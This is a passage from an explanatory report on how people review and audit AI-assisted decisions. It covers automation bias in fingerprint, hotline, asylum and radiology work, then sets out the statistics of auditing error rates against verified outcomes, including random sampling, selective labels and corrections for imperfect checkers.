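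They suggest several possible limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. The option they discuss most is a limit based on the examiner's confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review by a colleague or would not be allowed. If an examiner had low confidence in many features, several people could analyse the trace independently before any of them saw the suspect's sample.

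The benefits office could adopt the same rule. If an officer had recorded "grant" with high confidence and wanted to change it to "refuse" after seeing the AI's recommendation, the software would send the claim to a colleague who had seen neither answer. An officer who had been unsure could change the decision alone. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues and by Schlicker and colleagues, people gave up correct first answers. The rule would address this problem only for answers people had felt sure about.

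The limits can also prevent corrections. The Inspector General's 2011 review cites an earlier warning by Dror that a ban on all re-analysis might rule out good changes along with bad ones. A suspect's sample can alert an examiner to a real oversight, just as an AI's recommendation can alert the officer to a payslip they misread.

The 2015 proposal is a short letter that argues for the method without testing it, but the idea has since spread. A US lexicon of forensic terms now includes NIST's entry *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)*, and *Biased and Biasing* (2025) extends the method to detectives and prosecutors, who would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

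### The order of a candidate list

An examiner who has fully analysed the crime-scene print still has to work through the computer's candidates, and their order can affect the result. In an experiment published in 2012, Dror and colleagues gave each of 23 fingerprint examiners 160 lists of 15 candidates (3,680 lists in total) as part of their normal casework. The researchers controlled whether each list included the matching print and, if so, whether it appeared at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

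The matching print's position in the computer's candidate list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Their false matches were more likely to be with candidates near the top, even when the correct print was further down the same list. The computer's similarity scores for the matching prints had no clear effect.

This is stronger evidence than the Mayfield case because the researchers set the positions themselves and the examiners were doing what looked like ordinary work. It also shows a gap in evidence-first review. The FBI's rule protects the analysis of the crime-scene print, but the order of a ranked list still suggests an answer to examiners, since the right one is usually at the top. Shuffling the list would remove that signal, though examiners would probably take longer to find most matches.

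Scores may influence other people more. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, each with a similarity score that the researchers had assigned at random. They judged candidates with higher scores to look more like the perpetrator. Every candidate was innocent, but 74% of participants identified one as the perpetrator.

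### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

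For a time, a software fault caused some wrong scores to be displayed, mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of real entries. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and checked how closely the workers' decisions had followed the wrong ones.

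| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

The workers did use the score. They investigated 58% of the reports whose correct score called for mandatory investigation before the launch, and 71% after it. But they investigated these reports about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

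The hotline workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest range, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with the same displayed score and no error. This is the reverse of the pattern in mammography, where readers dealt with false alarms better than with missed cancers. A likely reason is that a hotline worker has just heard someone describe a child in danger, which is hard to ignore even if the score is low, whereas a radiologist has no one to point out a cancer that the AI missed. The need for a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from closing flagged reports.

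De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers succeeded mainly because they could still hear the call and open the records themselves. The fault had corrupted the score's inputs but not the records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The study can't confirm either explanation because it had no group of workers without access to the records and no group that had to decide before seeing the score. It provides evidence about access to raw case materials, but little about the effect of seeing them before the score, since workers could look at the score whenever they liked.

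"Wrong" also has a limited meaning here, because the researchers compared the displayed score with the one the model would have given without the fault, not with the child's actual circumstances. As a partial check, they report that when the screen showed 11 to 15 and the correct score was higher, more than half of the investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. This suggests that the workers were picking out families with real problems, but it doesn't show whether the families they didn't investigate had problems too.

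Some of the apparent skill could be an artefact. Records change as a case develops, for instance when a different adult becomes the suspected abuser, and a recalculated score may include what an investigation later found. In that case, the investigation would have raised the score. The researchers believe such changes had less effect than the database fault.

The workers also corrected many individual scores, apparently without recognising that the software was faulty. They saw only the score and none of the values used to calculate it. Showing those values might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it might also have led workers to trust the display and stop opening the original records.

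### Asylum files that arrive as summaries

A reviewer who reads an AI summary instead of the file loses the protection that the hotline workers had. The UK Home Office has built a language-model tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in 2024 pilots, decision-makers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

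Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Quality checks on a sample of decisions then gave similar results with and without the tool. But because the specialists had removed the flawed summaries they found, the pilot did not test what happens when a decision-maker relies on one. If the tool had the same error rate in normal use and nobody checked its summaries first, about 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000 would reach decision-makers.

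The comparison was also weak. The Home Office chose two offices because they were available, and the staff reported their own times. The test group logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95. In a survey of users, only 26 people answered, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries.

The evaluators interviewed 11 staff members to find out whether staff now relied too much on the tool, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision. But people are poor judges of such influence, as Koehler and Beauregard's experiment with historical dates showed.

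The summaries also didn't include references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved less time as a result. The lack of references also makes errors harder to catch, because a decision-maker who doubts a sentence has to search the whole interview for its source.

The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) says that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the saving presumably comes from finding their way around a case or refreshing their memory, as some users described. If they skip parts of the transcript, the summary has partly replaced the evidence. The pilot didn't measure which happened. A week earlier, Norris had answered a question about error rates by repeating the 9% and the 23%, although the 23% measures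 users' confidence, not errors.

Critics object that the summaries come between the claimant and the decision-maker. A legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN notes that the Home Office's tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than just indexing the original. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, applicants are not told when staff use the tools, so they have little chance to correct a summary. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. Such guidance could require staff to read the transcript before the summary, which would preserve the evidence-first order but probably reduce the 23-minute time saving.

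### Dividing the work instead

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol question whether a person and an AI should judge the same case at all. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so giving them its opinion often fails to help. They propose three ways of dividing the work:

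- The AI prepares the case, for example by drawing the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between these, perhaps having the AI go first with overnight chest X-rays and the doctor go first when teaching trainees. The proposal fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists were bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own reading. But an AI that prepares the patient's history can leave something out, just as an asylum summary can. And if the AI only drafts the report, it offers no second opinion that could reveal the radiologist's mistakes by disagreeing.

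Dividing cases between AI and humans has the most evidence behind it, though much of it comes from simulation. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used past German scans to test the design that PRAIM later used. At two sites not used to train the AI, the AI alone caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and the radiologist decided the rest, the combination caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the healthy women. Vara paid for the study. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not count any that both original readers had missed.

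Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar calculation on PRAIM's data, assuming that no radiologist read the scans that the AI considered normal. This would have cut the reading work by 57%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those scans. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots before adopting any of their models and to share the results openly. For scans that no radiologist reads, such a pilot would need a separate check of a random sample, because otherwise no one would see whether the AI had started missing more cancers.

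## How to design an audit against verified outcomes

A ground-truth audit gives the overseer an error rate, which they may use to decide whether to keep an AI system in use. Auditors can verify every sampled case correctly and still get a rate that is far off, because they drew the wrong cases or weighted them wrongly. They should therefore plan the steps in this order: define an error, define the population, draw the sample, verify each case, estimate the error rate and decide what to do about it.

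### Defining the error and the population

For food assistance, the obvious definition of an error is a recommendation to refuse an eligible household or pay an ineligible one, but this leaves many cases unclear. A household's income can be under the limit on the day of the decision and over it a month later. A claimant can be eligible but forget to send a payslip, so that the refusal follows the rules and still leaves an entitled family without help. The office should decide in writing how to count such cases before anyone opens a file, or people will be tempted to pick the definition that gives the more comfortable result. It should also count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, because they harm different people.

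An audit's result also depends on the unit it counts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The audit estimates the share of views, rather than posts, that went to content breaking the site's rules, because one post may get no views and another millions. A benefits office could similarly count claims, people or money, and an AI that is wrong on 2% of claims might be wrong on far more than 2% of the money.

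The audit's population is every decision the AI made or recommended in a stated period, including the awkward ones that offices will be tempted to leave out, such as claims that nobody reviewed or that the AI failed to score. If a type of case has no chance of selection, the audit provides no evidence about it, however large the sample. Pinterest's system gives unscored posts a stand-in risk score so they can still be sampled.

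The audit population should also include cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the AI was wrong on 50 cases and the reviewer disagreed with it on about 185. Auditors who checked only the disagreements would find the AI wrong in 42 of them, or 23%, although its true error rate was 5%. They would also miss all 7 or 8 errors that the reviewer shared, which evidence-first review cannot catch.

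### Why the sample must be random

Appeals, complaints and overrides are easy to count, but none gives a reliable error rate. For example, Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals appealed. An auditor could put the error rate at over 80%, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, or at about 6%, the share of all refusals that were reversed on appeal.

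The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) drew a random sample instead. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, describes an expert check of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, which found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far from either figure. The comparison is rough because the sample covered only 15 large insurers and because, as KFF points out, some appeals may succeed only because the first request lacked a document. The possibility of a missing document is another reason not to treat a successful appeal as a verified error. Appeals also can't reveal wrong approvals, since nobody appeals those. Appeal rates in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at one insurer to 19.9% at another, so a ranking of insurers by successful appeals would partly reflect how often their patients appeal.

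Complaints have the same weakness. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models them as the number of failures multiplied by the share of affected people who report one. If new users are half as likely to complain, complaints will halve even though the system fails just as often. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the amount of rule-breaking content people saw.

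Overrides reflect the reviewer's errors as well as the AI's. In the earlier audit of 500 claims, officers overrode the AI 50 times and the AI was wrong 50 times, but only 20 claims were in both groups, so the equal totals overstate how well the overrides matched the AI's errors.

In a random sample, cases can have different chances of selection, as long as the auditors know each chance and it is above zero. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that concentrates on doubtful cases. An expert checks every decision on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, plus a random fraction of the rest. An error found in a 5% spot check counts as 20 errors, because about 19 similar errors probably went unchecked. The method then raises or lowers the threshold to keep the share of AI errors that go unchecked close to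 a chosen target.

This works even if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but the office will then have to check more cases. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot check, it allows the share of escaped errors to miss the target by at least 20 percentage points after the AI has made 100 errors, and by at least 1 point after 2,000. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is always right.

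### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the error rate the auditors expect, *m* is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, they need 3.84 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.0001, or about 753 cases. The number hardly depends on how many decisions the office makes unless the total is small. For an office with 2,000 decisions, about 550 cases would do.

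If auditors check 300 cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one if a quarter of the audited items would fail, and that the same chance takes 459 audits if 1% would fail.

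Better systems therefore take more cases to audit. Estimating an error rate of 0.2% to within 0.1 points, the same relative precision as before, takes about 7,700 cases instead of 753. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about calibration, the match between an AI's stated confidence and its accuracy.

Small groups are a bigger problem in practice. Suppose 5% of claimants submit their documents in a foreign language. A random sample of 753 claims will include about 38 of theirs, and even if the AI was right about all 38, its error rate for the group could still be nearly 8%. To get 753 such claims from a random sample, the auditors would have to check about 15,000. Sampling the group separately requires far fewer checks, but the auditors have to decide in advance which groups they care about.

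Auditors can also run the audit in two waves, using the first to decide which records to check in the second. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) does this for an AI that labelled LinkedIn records. In a pilot of 350 records, the AI had missed 62 that it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 8. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the method directs the second wave to records the AI had not flagged. Pilot estimates can be wrong, though. In a test with artificial data, where misses caused 12% of the bias, a 400-record pilot estimated their share at 45%, and even 1,500 records gave an estimate of 21%.

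### Establishing what was true

The evidence an auditor can use to verify a case falls into three types, which the table lists from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome that becomes known later | A cancer diagnosis in the two years after screening; a loan default | Whether the event the AI predicted took place | Slow, and often missing for people the system refused |
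| Fresh investigation | Income records requested directly from an employer | Whether the facts behind the decision were correct | Costly and intrusive; can't settle a prediction |
| Expert re-judgement of the same file | An officer recalculates the household's income | Whether a competent person would have decided differently | Repeats any gap or forgery in the file |

The ranking of evidence depends partly on the question. Later events won't show whether a household was eligible in March any better than the employer's records do. Later outcomes are also more informative in aggregate than individually. If a bank correctly estimates a borrower's risk of default at 5% and the borrower defaults, the approval wasn't necessarily a mistake, but if 15% of borrowers with that estimate default, the estimates are wrong.

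Expert re-judgement is the weakest evidence because it only adds another opinion on the same documents. It is still adequate for checking whether the AI applied a rule correctly to undisputed facts.

Some audits combine types. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease. Every child with a positive result had a second, more thorough heart scan, and so did a random sample of those with negative results. At least two members of an expert panel read each of these scans without knowing the screening result, and a third settled disagreements. Scanning the sample of negatives let the researchers estimate how many cases the screening missed.

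Verifiers must not see the AI's decision, for the same reasons that apply to reviewers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of seeing it by having crowdworkers label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a majority vote decided the "true" labels. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against these labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

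GPT-4's answers hadn't changed. Having five people label each excerpt didn't help, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Those labels were a matter of interpretation, and checking payslips would probably leave less room for influence. It would still be unwise to let the auditor see the refusal letter first. The office should remove both the recommendation and the final decision from each file, and mix approvals with refusals so that auditors can't guess what was decided.

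In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a reviewer who could not see the AI's labels or reasons audited 1,000 of 19,405 records. As a result, the researchers cut one of the AI's totals by more than half.

Auditors also differ in strictness. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Average scores stopped rising when the stricter one joined partway through, but the researchers found that the AI was still improving after they adjusted for which reviewer had scored each recording. They could make this adjustment only because the two had scored the same batches. If an office replaces all its auditors at once, it will not know whether a change in scores comes from the AI or the auditing.

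### Refused applicants and the selective labels problem

Sometimes an outcome can't be verified because the decision prevented it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released that person. Because judges chose to release defendants who looked safe, the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

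D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the AI would have refused, the company could see from the repayment records who was right. It had no such records for applications that the officers refused and the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

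Without further assumptions, the auditor can calculate only a range. Suppose the AI would approve 750 applications, of which the officers approved 650 and refused 100. If 39 of the 650 borrowers defaulted, the AI's approvals would have led to between 39 and 139 defaults, a rate of 5% to 19%. Estimating the 100 missing outcomes from similar approved applicants is risky, because the officers may have refused those 100 applicants for reasons the file doesn't show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only ranges when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the data.

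The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. Kreditech, a German lender, made 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), the default rate on these loans was 1.7 times the rate on loans approved in the normal way. About 31% of the lender's other applicants had been refused, which implies that refused applicants would have defaulted roughly three times as often as accepted ones. The scoring was evidently useful, but the lender could not have measured how useful from its normally approved loans alone.

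Random approval is acceptable only if a wrong approval does little harm. A small loan to someone who can't repay it leaves that person in debt, and a court that released defendants by lottery would put other people at risk. An office can limit the harm by keeping sums small or by randomising only among borderline cases. Random refusals are much harder to justify because they deny qualified people something they should receive, and they are unnecessary here because the outcomes of approved cases are already visible.

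A full investigation of refused cases avoids the lottery and works well for benefits, where employers' records can confirm whether someone was eligible. It can't reveal whether someone would have repaid a loan that was never made. It also burdens people who have already been refused once, for example with home visits or requests for bank statements, and the office should be ready to pay those who turn out to be eligible. In medicine the investigation may be too dangerous to justify. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many cancers the test misses. Few would perform biopsies on men with normal results just to find out.

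The third remedy compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version contraction. If two judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants, the lenient one might release 900 and the strict one 800. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and has the AI remove the 100 it considers riskiest. If fewer people failed to appear in court among the remaining 800 than among the 800 the strict judge released, the AI chose better than the strict judge. The comparison is fair only if defendants are assigned to judges at random, and it gives no information about the 100 people the lenient judge detained.

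Contraction has an ethical advantage because nobody is treated differently for the sake of the audit. However, it relies on an existing unfairness, since a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge happens to hear the case. An office should not create such differences on purpose.

Two weaker methods need no experiment. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses refused applicants' credit reports to see whether they repaid other loans. More than 90% of the applicants in its data had at least one other loan, but someone who repays a car loan might still have defaulted on a larger mortgage. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would hide errors they all share, which an audit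 is partly meant to find.

### Turning the sample into an error rate

Suppose the benefits AI approved 9,000 claims last year and refused 1,000. The auditors draw 200 at random from each group and find 4 wrong approvals and 20 wrong refusals.

| | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 100 |
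| All | 10,000 | 400 | 24 | 2.8% | 280 |

It's tempting to divide 24 by 400 and report 6%. This is wrong because refusals make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the decisions. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its size:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

The margin of error also uses the weights, which are squared:

1.96 × √(0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200 + 0.1² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

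The true rate is therefore probably between 1.0% and 4.6%. If the auditors had split the 400 checks in proportion to the groups, with 360 approvals and 40 refusals, the overall margin would have been slightly narrower, at about 1.6 points. But the margin for refusals, the decisions in which people lose their food assistance, would have been about 9 points instead of 4.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the approvals. Each error found there stands for 45 in the population, so one more or one fewer would move the overall rate by nearly half a point. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* similarly reports that, in studies of medical tests, statistical corrections for unchecked patients become unreliable when researchers have found only a few missed cases.

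### When the verification is imperfect

So far, we have assumed that the verifiers make no mistakes. In reality, they will miss some errors and mark some correct decisions as errors. The second problem is much worse when the true error rate is low. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a checker wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless content, about half of its flags will be wrong.

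A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for this:

true error rate = (share marked as errors − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of real errors the verifiers catch, and *f* is the share of correct decisions they wrongly mark as errors. Suppose they mark 5% of a sample as errors, with *s* = 80% and *f* = 3%. The true error rate is then 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or 2.6%, about half the raw 5%.

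To estimate *s* and *f*, the office needs some cases in which a stronger method has settled the answer, such as checking employers' records when the verifiers had used only the file. The correction is very sensitive to these numbers. If *f* were 4% instead of 3%, the estimate would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers, and therefore includes the uncertainty about *s* and *f* in the margin of error. In one of its examples, about 200 cases with human answers give an interval 10 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for an error rate of 2% or 3%.

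Poor checkers make this worse because the formula divides by *s* − *f*. A difference of 0.2 multiplies any uncertainty in the raw figure by five. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrected figures can even rank two systems in the wrong order. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about AI agents that handle transactions, argues that when an automatic checker finds no errors, the result puts no limit on the true error rate until people have checked some cases independently.

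### Correcting many machine labels with a small sample

A second AI can label every decision cheaply, but its labels don't count as verified outcomes. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes use of such labels without trusting them. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average, which in an audit becomes

error rate = (rate according to the machine, all cases) + (verified rate − machine's rate, sampled cases)

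Suppose a machine checker marks 4.4% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. Auditors verify a random 500 and find 15 errors (3%), while the checker marked 20 of the same 500 (4%). The checker's rate is one percentage point too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 4.4% − 1% = 3.4%.

The benefit is a smaller margin of error, and a more accurate checker reduces it further. The 500 verified cases alone would give a margin of 1.5 percentage points. If the checker caught 12 of the 15 real errors in the sample and raised 8 false alarms, it made 11 mistakes, and the margin would fall only to about 1.3 points. A checker that made only 3 mistakes would reduce it to about 0.7. One that made more mistakes than there were real errors would increase the margin, but a refinement of the method, *PPI++* (2023), avoids most of this increase by automatically giving less weight to unhelpful labels.

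The method requires no assumptions about how the machine works, but the verified cases must be representative of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased if the verified cases come from a different mix, such as last year's claims. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix differs, as long as *s* and *f* stay the same.

### Deciding, and when to audit again

The overseer should choose the consequences before seeing the result. If the benefits office had promised to suspend the AI at an error rate clearly above 5%, it could keep using the AI after an estimate of 2.8% (1.0% to 4.6%). With a limit of 3%, the audit would be inconclusive and the office would have to check more cases. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value if no result could change what the organisation does.

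The office might act differently on refusals and approvals. The auditors found mistakes in 20 of the 200 refusals they checked, so about 80 more probably remain among the 800 they didn't check. Reopening all 800 would correct about one mistake for every ten files. Reopening the unchecked approvals would correct only about one mistake for every 50 files, so the office might fix how the software handles approvals and leave the old decisions alone.

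How soon the result goes out of date depends on how fast the system changes. Zhang and Esposito treat the AI's quality as something that wanders, so that uncertainty about it grows each week after an audit. For the interviewing AI, after about five weeks they could no longer rule out a change as large as the one that followed its biggest software update. This estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks. They also derive a rule for the best interval between audits when each one is precise:

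interval = √(2 × cost of an audit ÷ (cost of being wrong × speed of drift))

An office whose system drifts four times as fast should audit twice as often. It should audit both after every known update and between updates, because most of the change in the interviewing AI's scores happened between updates, with nothing in the company's records to explain it.

Detecting a small change in the error rate between two audits can take thousands of cases. If one audit of 753 cases finds 2% errors and the next finds 3%, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size would require about 3,800 cases in each audit.

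Smaller, regular audits can do better if the office adds up the results. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose the office checks 200 cases a month and expects 4 errors. If the true error rate rises to 3.5%, it will find about 7, but it would find 7 or more by chance in about one month in nine even if the rate hadn't changed. So each month the office subtracts 5 (the expected 4 plus an allowance of 1) from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. At 7 errors a month the total grows by 2 each time, so an alarm set at 8 would sound in the fourth month. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses CUSUM to watch for a gradual return of unequal treatment between groups, though only in simulated data.

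An office that tests 20 groups every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of months. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examined five automatic detectors over simulated 30-day periods and found that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms but often missed real changes. After an alarm at Pinterest, staff relabel the same sample and send the most influential cases to experts before anyone accepts that the change is real.

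It also helps to keep a fixed set of verified cases and rerun the AI on it after each update, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the software. A fixed set can't show whether this year's claimants differ from last year's, so the office still needs fresh random samples.

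## What audits of real decisions have found

Government offices checked benefit decisions against independently established facts long before they used AI, and the largest ground-truth audits still examine decisions made by people using ordinary software. The first five audits described here differ in who or what made the decisions and how the auditors learned the truth.

| Audit | Who or what decided | Cases checked | Source of the verified outcome |
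|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance | State staff and ordinary software | Random sample every week | Investigators question claimants and employers |
| US food assistance | Caseworkers and ordinary software | Random sample, with a federal re-check of about half | Fresh review of each household's eligibility |
| Michigan fraud findings | Simple automation, sometimes with an investigator | Every finding that nobody appealed | Agency staff judge the case again |
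| Legal document review | Keyword searches or machine learning | Random sample of rejected documents | Lawyers read the documents |
| Swedish breast screening | Radiologists with AI | Everyone in a randomised trial | Cancers that doctors diagnose later |

### Unemployment claims, investigated again from the start

US states audit their own unemployment insurance every week through a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM). Its data on payments go back to 1988 and its data on refusals to 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state draws at least 480 payments a year at random, or 360 in the ten smallest states. It also draws 150 of each of three kinds of refusal: those concerning the claimant's past earnings, the reason the job ended, and continuing requirements such as being available for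 work.

An investigator then reconstructs the claim. For a payment, the investigator checks the person's past wages, why they lost their job, and whether they were looking for work in the week in question. Each paid claimant is also checked against a national register of new hires, which can reveal people who started a job and kept claiming. For a refusal, the investigator checks only the issue behind it. If the state refused someone for being unavailable for work, for example, the investigator doesn't check their wages.

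The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* gives detailed results for July 2022 to June 2023.

| Decision | Cases completed | Wrong | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments (share of money overpaid) | 23,311 | 14.3% | 1.0 |
| Refusals over past earnings | 7,469 | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Refusals over the reason the job ended | 7,719 | 11.1% | 0.7 |
| Refusals over continuing requirements | 7,726 | 12.9% | 0.7 |

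States issued about 6.1 million refusals of these kinds that year, so at those rates roughly 743,000 would have been wrong. The agencies or an appeal had already corrected about 119,000 of them by the time the investigators finished, but the other 84% might have stood if nobody had checked.

The official error rate excludes these refusals because it covers only money that the states paid. For the 2025 fiscal year, the rate was 13.14%, or $4.95 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*. Another 1.7% of the money went to payments that the auditors could not classify.

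A payment can also be wrong when the judgement behind it was sound. In the 2022–23 results, the state agency was wholly or partly responsible for overpayments worth 3.3% of the money paid, less than a quarter of all overpayments. Claimants, employers and others caused the rest, for example when an employer failed to answer a question about wages. Even a reviewer who read the file perfectly would have missed many of these errors, because the file didn't contain the relevant fact.

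This kind of verification is expensive. State staff spend 10.2 hours checking each payment and about 6.7 checking each refusal, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024). Their time costs $23.0 million for about 47,000 cases a year, or about $490 a case. Including the time of claimants, employers and others raises the total to $32.5 million, still only about 0.1% of the benefits paid.

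Cheaper verification may find fewer errors. In 1991 the Department tried telephone interviews in four states, which cost about half as much as visits. The interviews uncovered almost the same rate of overpayment as visits in one state, but only 60% as much in the other three. In the year to June 2024, investigators met fewer than 1% of paid claimants in person and didn't interview about a fifth of them at all. If the 1991 result still holds, the official overpayment rate is too low, although the register of new hires, which investigators have had to use since 2008, probably makes up some of the difference.

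The audits have not clearly made decisions more accurate. The official error rate was 10.3% in 2004 and mostly stayed between 9% and 13% until 2020. It rose to 21.5% in 2022, after the surge in pandemic claims, and has fallen each year since. A state can use BAM to find where it makes improper payments, but it still has to fix the cause. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor found that the state's improper payment rate averaged 22%. The state did not add a system for recording claimants' job searches to its weekly certification until December 2025, more than three years after it received federal money for the work.

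### Food assistance, where states grade themselves

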